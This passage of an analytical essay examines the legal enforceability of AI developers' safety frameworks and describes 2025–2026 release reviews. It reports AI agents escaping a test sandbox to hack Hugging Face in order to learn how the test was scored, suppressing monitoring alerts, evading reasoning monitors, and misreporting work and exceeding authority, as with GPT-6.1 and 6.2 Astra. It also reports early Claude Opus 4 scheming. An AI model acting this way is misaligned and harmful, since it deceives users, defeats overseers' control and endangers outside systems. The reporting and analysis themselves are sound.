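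Customers might also struggle to enforce a developer's framework in court. Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA after the attacks of September 2001, although the privacy policy on its website seemed to rule this out. Passengers sued for breach of contract, and in 2004 federal courts in Minnesota and North Dakota rejected their claims, partly because a general statement of company policy isn't normally a contract. A business that buys access to a model would have a stronger case if its agreement with the developer repeated the framework's terms.

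Employees may have the best claim, since courts sometimes treat a company's published policies as part of its agreement with its staff. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had promised its managers job security for as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It later withdrew the policy, although no such change had occurred. The California Supreme Court allowed this, but only because the policy had been in force for a reasonable time, the company had given reasonable notice and the managers kept the benefits they had already earned.

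Anthropic can publish a weaker policy on the day it takes effect. *Asmus* suggests that the company would owe an employee more notice if she could show that the policy was part of her contract. She would still have to show what she had lost, and if she kept her job and salary when the company skipped a safety review, she would have lost very little that a court can measure.

### Has the company promised anything?

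If a customer negotiated a contract that included the whole framework, a court would have to decide which of the framework's sentences are promises. Under the Restatement, words that leave the speaker free to do as it likes are an illusory promise and can't support a contract.

In the New York case *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895), a creditor agreed to hold a debtor's note until he wanted his money, then waited about two years. The court found that he had promised nothing, because he could have demanded payment the next day, and his waiting did not change that. Similarly, Anthropic's six-week training delay is not evidence that it was bound to delay.

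Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" is slightly more than an illusory promise, because the company would break it if nobody there ever thought about a pause.

Judges sometimes infer a promise that a contract doesn't state. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), Lady Duff-Gordon, a fashion designer, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to sell her endorsements in return for half the profits, but Wood did not expressly promise to do any work. Judge Cardozo inferred a promise to make reasonable efforts, because otherwise she would have depended entirely on Wood's goodwill and got nothing in return. Courts do this when both sides plainly meant to make a binding deal, which is difficult to argue about a policy that Anthropic describes as voluntary.

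### Terms left for later

A promise can also fail because it leaves out something essential. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), a tenant had the right to renew a lease at a rent "to be agreed upon". New York's highest court refused to enforce that right because the lease gave no method for setting the rent, and the judges would not supply one. They would have enforced a lease that set the rent by a formula or left it to an arbitrator.

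Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 had the same gap. It gave a clear deadline but no method for writing the definition, so a judge could have found that Anthropic missed the deadline but could hardly have written the ASL-4 safeguards on the company's behalf.

California courts distinguish the duty to go through a process from the duty to reach a result. In *Copeland v. Baskin Robbins U.S.A.* (2002), the ice cream company agreed to negotiate a deal with the buyer of one of its factories, then broke off the talks. The appeal court held that a promise to negotiate can be binding even though nobody can know what the parties would have agreed. Because of that uncertainty, the buyer could claim only what he had spent in reliance on the promise, not the profits he might have made from a deal.

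A court could similarly enforce a developer's promise to hold a safety review, but a customer who won would have trouble proving any loss beyond the money spent preparing for the review.

### Satisfaction and good faith

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model rated High externally, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether they do. Contracts often similarly depend on one party's satisfaction, and courts have a settled method for handling such contracts.

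The leading California case is *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958). Peter Mattei agreed to buy land for a shopping centre, provided he could first obtain leases that satisfied him. The seller backed out, arguing that Mattei had promised nothing because he could always declare himself dissatisfied. The court held the seller to the deal because Mattei had to judge the leases in good faith.

Courts use two tests for satisfaction. If the question concerns something like mechanical fitness or commercial quality, they ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns taste or personal judgement, they ask only whether the party was honestly satisfied. The Restatement recommends the first test wherever it is practicable. In *Mattei* the court used the second, because the quality of a set of leases depends on too many factors for a reasonable-person test to work.

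The choice between these tests would probably decide a case about a model. Whether a safeguard blocks jailbreaks looks like a question of mechanical fitness, and experts could give evidence about it. Deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough looks more like judging the leases in *Mattei*. On that question, OpenAI's leaders would win if they honestly believed the safeguards were good enough, even if most experts disagreed. They could lose if they had approved the release without reading the Safeguards Report, or had written to one another that they didn't believe it.

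Under the Restatement, parties must perform every contract in good faith. This duty would help against merely technical compliance. For example, OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and a one-page specification written merely to end the halt would not be good-faith performance. But the duty only governs a contract that already exists, and California courts are reluctant to use it to limit an express right to choose. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a record company had a contractual right to refrain from marketing Tom Waits's recordings, and the court would not limit that right by implying a duty of good faith.

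### Reliance on a promise

Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, a person who has acted on a promise can sometimes enforce it without having given anything in exchange. Section 90 of the Restatement says that if someone acts on a promise, and the speaker should have expected this, a court can enforce the promise as far as necessary to avoid injustice.

Anthropic's old pause pledge is the most plausible candidate for enforcement, because critics say that staff and supporters relied on it. For example, a researcher who, because of the pledge, chose a job at Anthropic paying $700,000 a year over one elsewhere paying $900,000 might sue for the difference after the company dropped it. She would need to show that the pledge was a clear promise, and Anthropic would point out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Even if she won, the court would probably award her some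 of the lost $200,000 a year, and would be very unlikely to order Anthropic to stop training models.

Most of the people a dangerous model might harm have never dealt with the company, so contract law does little for them. But a developer that wants to bind itself can make a contract with an outside party. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research is a small-scale example. If the contract contains the publication terms Apollo has described, Apollo could sue OpenAI for trying to suppress an unfavourable finding. A developer could also promise an evaluator not to release a model until the evaluator has finished, and agree in advance what it would owe for breaking that promise. The sum would have to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, because courts don't enforce contractual penalties.

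### When a broken promise becomes a deception

Deception law doesn't require a contract. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and every state has a similar law. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it matters to their choices.

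The FTC has for years used Section 5 against companies that don't follow their published privacy policies. Its 2017 case against Uber is closely relevant to safety reviews. Uber had said that it closely monitored employees' access to customers' data. According to the FTC, the company built an automated system to do this but stopped using it within a year. Uber settled the case. The company had no duty to make the statement, but once it did, it had to keep the statement true.

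"We review every model before release" is the same kind of statement. It describes a practice that anyone with the developer's records can verify. If the developer releases one model without the review and leaves the sentence on its website, the sentence is false.

"We take safety seriously" is probably too vague for a court to enforce. Lawyers call such claims puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. A company could make this claim whether or not it held any reviews, and no document would prove it wrong.

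| Statement | What would make it misleading | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews covered models before release | OpenAI released a covered model without the review | Dates and minutes |
| OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Its leaders didn't believe this, or had no reasonable basis for it | Test results and internal objections |
| Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" | Nobody considered it when the occasion arose | Internal messages |
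| Safety is "core to our mission" (OpenAI) | Very little, unless a more specific claim accompanies it | Unclear |

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally, quotes the last statement in the table. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on users and has little to do with release reviews, but it shows how a state can deal with a vague statement by putting it beside narrower ones. The complaint also cites messages telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and advertisements that don't mention that it makes mistakes. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. According to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state also wants the court to declare the way OpenAI markets and distributes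 ChatGPT a public nuisance.

A company's promise about what it will do is harder to challenge as deceptive than a claim about what it already does. The promise is deceptive at the outset only if the company doesn't intend to keep it. If a company sincerely promises in March to hold a later review and changes its mind in June, it didn't lie in March, but it may mislead people if it leaves the promise in place after June.

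Changing the published text therefore removes most of the risk. The FTC set one limit on this in its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The agency objected that the company had collected customers' data under one privacy policy and then applied a looser one to the same data. A developer that weakens its framework before training a new model hasn't taken anything from customers under the old terms, so they would struggle to make the same complaint.

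Private citizens also can't sue under Section 5, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek large penalties if the company violates that order. The developer's statement must also matter to consumers. The FTC normally presumes that safety claims do, but a developer could argue that someone choosing a chatbot to write emails doesn't care how the company tests for help with biological weapons.

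### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

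The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent under this law, the state only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, it doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any particular person relied on what it said.

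California has challenged statements that can be checked against the facts. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. But by OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. If a court accepts these facts, OpenAI will find it hard to defend "constant oversight" as puffery.

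California Attorney General Bonta then alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He doesn't name the policies in that paragraph, but it deals with monitoring and test environments, so the state may mean OpenAI's rules for running experiments and not the Preparedness Framework. In a later passage quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta contrasts the company's assurances with models that disobey instructions, cheat and deceive their monitors. He also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

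The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Associated Press report, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* don't mention SB 53 or the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 could still come into the case, since a breach of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state can win the deception claim without SB 53 by proving that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, whatever the framework required.

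This route may also cost OpenAI more than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, which the trial judge had set at $1,250 per violation. It is uncertain how many violations a court would find in a few statements on OpenAI's website.

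### Public nuisance

California's second claim, public nuisance, doesn't depend on any promise. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as public health or safety. The state says OpenAI's testing qualifies because it endangers anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

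For deferred decisions, a nuisance claim could be more important than a deception claim. A developer whose framework lets it weigh benefits against risks can defend against a deception claim by showing that it did so. That defense would not work against a nuisance claim, because the court decides for itself whether the danger was unreasonable. A nuisance claim also covers testing done long before any release review.

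But nuisance law doesn't fit this situation well. The main Californian precedent for using it against a product is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeal court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was hazardous. That paint was still on the walls, whereas OpenAI can argue that it has since changed its testing and that a past break-in is not a continuing danger. The state answers that the threat continues because OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on the company's own systems.

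The state wants the court to make OpenAI pay penalties, change its business practices, and give up profits from the risky ones. An injunction requiring those changes would matter most. If a judge ordered OpenAI to test certain models only under live monitoring, the company could no longer drop that safeguard by amending a policy. It would have to ask the court to change the order, and could be punished for contempt if it didn't comply.

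A private plaintiff has asked for something closer to enforcement of the framework itself. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in Hawaii, also based partly on public nuisance, that seeks a pause until OpenAI adopts safety measures it has called necessary. These include the safety framework it published and its former commitment to spend 20% of its resources on safety research. The plaintiff uses the framework to describe adequate safety, which doesn't require a contract, but must still prove the nuisance. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that Anthropic also faces a suit, in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses it and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause a catastrophe.

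OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He promised that the company would keep cooperating with the Attorney General's office.

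The state disputes that OpenAI has cooperated much. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. If the case continues, the state can use the court's power to demand documents. Unless the judge keeps them confidential, these documents might show outsiders for the first time how OpenAI's reviewers reached a decision.

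### What the stock market listing adds

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each when it joined the Nasdaq in November 2026. They closed the first day at $97.17, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Anthropic's statements about safety are now also statements to investors, who have strong rights against companies that mislead them.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for a materially false or misleading statement in its registration statement, the filing that includes the prospectus. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally sue under Rule 10b-5, which requires them to show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

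These claims can far exceed SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If the prospectus had contained a false statement about safety reviews and the share price had fallen to $70 when the truth came out, an investor who bought at the offering price and still held the shares could have claimed up to $13 per share. The total for all 980 million shares would have been about $12.7 billion, less any part of the fall that had another cause.

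But Anthropic told investors plainly how uncertain its release decisions are. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the filing, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that some abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes another warning, that AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

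These warnings fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, and they protect the company because an investor who has read that Anthropic might misjudge a model can't easily claim to have been deceived when Anthropic misjudges one. Under securities law, a company lowers its legal risk by admitting that it has promised little, so its lawyers have the same reason to be vague as they do under SB 53.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, such as that it never asked a lawyer or ignored the lawyer's answer. "We believe the benefits of this model justify its risks" is also an opinion. If a developer put that in a prospectus without having held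 its release review, or after its own reviewers had objected, investors would have a serious claim. A warning can also mislead if it describes something as a possibility when the company knows it has already happened.

On the day of the listing, Amodei went further than the prospectus and promised to pace the training and deployment of AI, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The standard is the company's own confidence, so an investor who sued over a rushed release would have to show that Amodei didn't mean the promise when he made it, or that the company later claimed a confidence it lacked. Courts have often dismissed shareholders' claims about general assurances like this. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court found a health insurer's statements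 about its commitment to compliance too generic for investors to rely on.

Investors can also sue only over their own losses. If Anthropic released a dangerous model after a careless review and its share price rose, no shareholder would have a loss to sue over, even if the release had put the public at great risk.

### Directors of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of such a corporation have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the corporation's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

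The duty to balance puts little pressure on directors to delay a profitable model. Under the Delaware statute, a director who is informed and has no conflict of interest meets the duty as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve the decision. A board that read an alarming Risk Report, discussed it and kept the model on sale would usually meet that standard.

Only shareholders can enforce the duty, although the public is among those it is supposed to protect. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. At Anthropic's first closing price, about 20,600 shares would have been enough, which many investment funds could afford. Outside shareholders may have few other tools, because the prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, gives the founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

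Directors face more legal risk if they never ask about safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the board of Blue Bell Creameries after the company's contaminated ice cream killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk the company faced. An AI company's directors could face a similar claim if they had no way of learning what its safety reviews found. If they had received the reviews regularly and made a poor decision, the claim would probably fail.

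OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on paper. When Delaware's Attorney General agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in October 2025, she announced terms requiring its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. OpenAI made that commitment to a public official with power over the non-profit that controls the company, so the commitment, unlike OpenAI's published framework, has a counterparty who can object if the company stops keeping it.

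## What happened when the reviews took place?

Courts have hardly begun to test these promises, so most of the evidence comes from what developers did when a model came up for review. In the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, developers released one model under stricter safeguards, restricted or delayed several others, and launched one model three weeks before publishing any safety report on it.

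### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its policy required a full assessment of any model much more capable than the last. As part of that assessment, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of the model that had no safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the first group's plans and 63% for the second's. The result was worrying but not decisive, because a good written plan is much easier to produce than a working weapon. Since Anthropic could not rule the danger out, its policy required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards by default.

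On the same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ordinary safeguards because it had concluded that this model didn't need more. Anthropic treated the two models differently, which is fairly good evidence that the rule affected its decisions.

The policy gave the decision to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. They also had advice from an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, not to deploy an early version of the model, even internally, because Apollo had found that it readily schemed and deceived. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem before the release. The policy didn't oblige the company to follow Apollo's advice or to ask for a second opinion on the final model.

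The main ASL-3 protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for weapons material. In a January 2025 paper, Anthropic's researchers estimated that an earlier set added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and slightly increased its refusals of harmless requests. But Anthropic launched the model and its safeguards together, so the precaution didn't visibly delay sales. Anthropic also published the system card and a separate report on the safeguards.

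### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up more with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and did not put on general sale. The company said the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could have used the model to find such flaws too, so Anthropic limited access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to let them repair important software first.

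Anthropic wrote in the system card that the restriction did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's text supports that account, because it had no capability threshold for cyberattacks and since February had not made any release depend on a particular finding. The policy required Anthropic to publish its analysis of the model but would have allowed it to sell the model to everyone. Anthropic had confirmed that it was free to pause only five days before the announcement.

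Anthropic gave up the revenue from general sales and promised the participants up to $100 million in free use. But the restriction also had commercial advantages. It advertised the model's power, and a company with limited computing capacity might have wanted to start with few customers anyway. Outsiders can't tell how much these advantages influenced the decision.

Anthropic also held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview. It said it had never held such a review before. The 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November is similar but longer, and it restricts only some kinds of research. Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos Preview and a separate assessment of the risk that the model might act against its makers' wishes.

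### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and within days offered it to everyone with a free Gemini account. It published no safety report at the time. TechCrunch and Fortune pointed out the omission in early April, and Fortune compared it with the promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit.

Google replied that it had tested the model for safety before release. It said it had not yet published a model card, a short report on the model's abilities and limits, because the model was still experimental. Google said it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release and before general availability in June. Outside experts complained that the card did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

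Google later reported that the model had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, a warning level below the capability threshold. Once a model reaches such a level, internal bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council have to approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The plan doesn't have to delay the model, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Google did not say who had approved the March release.

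In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company said that it was honouring the commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute.

A late report doesn't prove that the review was late. If Google's account is right, it did the review on time and was late only in publishing the results. But during those three weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether the review had been done. Google's defence also depended on what counts as a release. If a company can call a model experimental while millions of people use it, it can postpone any duty that begins with general availability.

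California's SB 53 now makes this harder, because it requires large developers to provide a summary of their risk assessment when they deploy a new model. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, but a developer would have difficulty describing a free product open to the public that way.

### The Hugging Face attack

At OpenAI, the most serious failure of 2026 happened during testing, before any release review. Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their restricted environment and into Hugging Face. According to the Tribune, they first exploited an unknown flaw in an internal server that stored software packages, which gave them access to the internet. They then gained greater privileges on OpenAI's research systems and moved from one machine to another. Finally, they got into Hugging Face's production systems and reached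 solutions to the test in its database.

METR's investigators reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They thought its main aim was to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

A review before release could not have prevented the attack, because the attack happened during tests that developers have to run to get evidence for the review. OpenAI (2026) later said that the safeguards on its public products, which its researchers had left off for the tests, would probably have stopped it.

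OpenAI had recently received a milder warning about the limits of its tests. In July, it disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks, after failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that could pause a session if the model seemed to be getting round a restriction.

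After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other workloads could resume.

### Astra in August

OpenAI was still making these repairs when new test results came in for Astra, the model it planned to release next. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinion. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

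On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much the work cost.

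OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring overhead applies only to the computing that runs the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half, for example, the overhead would be 10% of the total.

Under the monitoring rules, when the system raises its most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

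### The release of Astra

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and classed Astra as Critical on 1 September. The evidence included full marks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

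In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra attacked a well-protected browser. It found new flaws and combined them so that opening a web file let it run commands on the computer itself. It also worked out how an ordinary user could take complete control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI announced in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. After training, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra didn't refuse every request, the company also relies on classifiers, account checks and investigations afterwards.

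The other danger was that Astra might attack somebody without being asked. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack and added tempting but forbidden targets. Sol tried to reach them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way when it doesn't think it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi describes the September version of Astra as already highly aware of evaluations, so the result may understate how often it would try to reach such targets in real use.

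OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September but reserved its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the company warned other customers to expect false alarms, which could stop long-running tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore still released the model, after accepting a delay of several weeks and a less convenient product.

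The developer published much of its evidence before the release and promised more in the system card. It used the words "we believe" when discussing whether the safeguards were adequate, and did not name the people who had judged them.

### The eleven-day pause

Less than three weeks later, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had learned of the attack from its victim. The Tribune reports that, according to a simulation of the July attack, the expanded monitoring would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

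OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found new flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration, some of which let them reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

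METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume training.

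The pause had a better default than Anthropic's January date, because training stayed stopped until OpenAI was satisfied. OpenAI published the reason for the pause, its length and some of the flaws it had repaired. It later said the decision had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's 30 November post. Eleven days is short compared with the years a full pause might take, but OpenAI stopped all of this work while competitors could continue theirs.

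### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model deceived users more than its predecessor did, sometimes by misreporting what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

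Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, publicly explained the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She also said that safety involves trade-offs. Her explanation was more informative than most announcements of a delay because she named the subjects of the failed tests. But OpenAI did not say what score would have met the bar, or whether Jain had made the decision or was reporting one made by the company's leaders.

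The model would have gone into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI dropped the October launch on the eve of its annual developer conference, the same day Anthropic released a competing model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further for later versions, so it could recover some of the model's value.

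On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company presented it as its best model for complex professional work. OpenAI's system card says GPT-6.2 performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

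OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because it misreported its work, then released a successor that was worse than GPT-6 in one aspect of reporting. The successor may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 overall. To tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both, an outsider would need their scores on the same tests and the score that OpenAI required.

GPT-6.2 was also the first model with High self-improvement ability that OpenAI released to the public. thezvi praises the company for admitting this but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough in a serious case. The framework required only stronger security at that level, so the designation did not oblige OpenAI to hold the model back.

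### Safety cases for training

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI published guidelines for the safety cases it wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case would have to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it for problems.

卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI's guidelines require someone from another team to write a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team must reply. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the training run.

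The head of safety has a power to refuse that OpenAI's framework doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group. All the reviewers work for OpenAI, but a chief executive who wanted to go ahead would have to persuade every one of them or override the guidelines. The board's Safety and Security Committee would have access to the safety case, and auditors would have enough access to check it. If staff found a new flaw that might undermine the safety case, they would activate a plan to pause every affected run.

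OpenAI described the guidelines as practices that it was still introducing and expected to change. By November, it had built some of them into its computer systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service that every research job must consult before a model can produce output. If a model acts as an agent in a job, staff must link that job to an approved safety case. When somebody orders a job to stop, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all jobs.

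This is a stronger default than a written policy because a researcher who forgets the rule can't carry on. But a technical block only enforces the need for approval, so if senior leaders approve a weak safety case, Control Room will let the job run.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They don't cover use by staff or release to the public. For Astra, OpenAI also introduced a mandatory alignment test before wider internal use. The November stage reviews then extended the practice of reviewing before each step to all three stages of a model's life.

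The protections these reviews rely on change as a model gains access to more people and systems. During research, OpenAI assumes it can't yet rely on the model's alignment, so it keeps frontier training off the live internet and has its strongest models attack the barriers. After release, it can't isolate a model this way, so it depends more on alignment and product controls. OpenAI has named reviewers who can each block a training run, but it has named none for the stage reviews.

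### What OpenAI's framework required

The Preparedness Framework required some of OpenAI's actions in 2026. OpenAI had to test Astra before releasing it. Once it classed the model as Critical, it needed adequate safeguards for further development and for release, and limiting access to the cyber tools was one way to provide them. After the Hugging Face attack, it also had to re-examine the safeguards that had failed.

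In other respects OpenAI did more than its framework required. The framework set no fixed consequence for a finding of "cannot rule out", but the company announced that finding within a day and paused some of the work on Astra. Its two-week pause in August also covered other models intended for deployment. After the September incident, it had to re-examine its safeguards, and it could hardly have kept training the model that had escaped if that model was at the Critical level. But no clause required it to stop training and evaluating all its most capable models for 11 days. It also introduced the safety cases and stage reviews on its own initiative.

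GPT-6.1 is harder to classify. OpenAI presented its decision as based on its own alignment standards. But in September it had interpreted the Critical cyber standard to cover unauthorised actions by a model as well as misuse by people. If GPT-6.1 had Critical cyber ability, as the versions before and after it did, a tendency to exceed its authority could have made it fail that standard, though OpenAI didn't give this as the reason.

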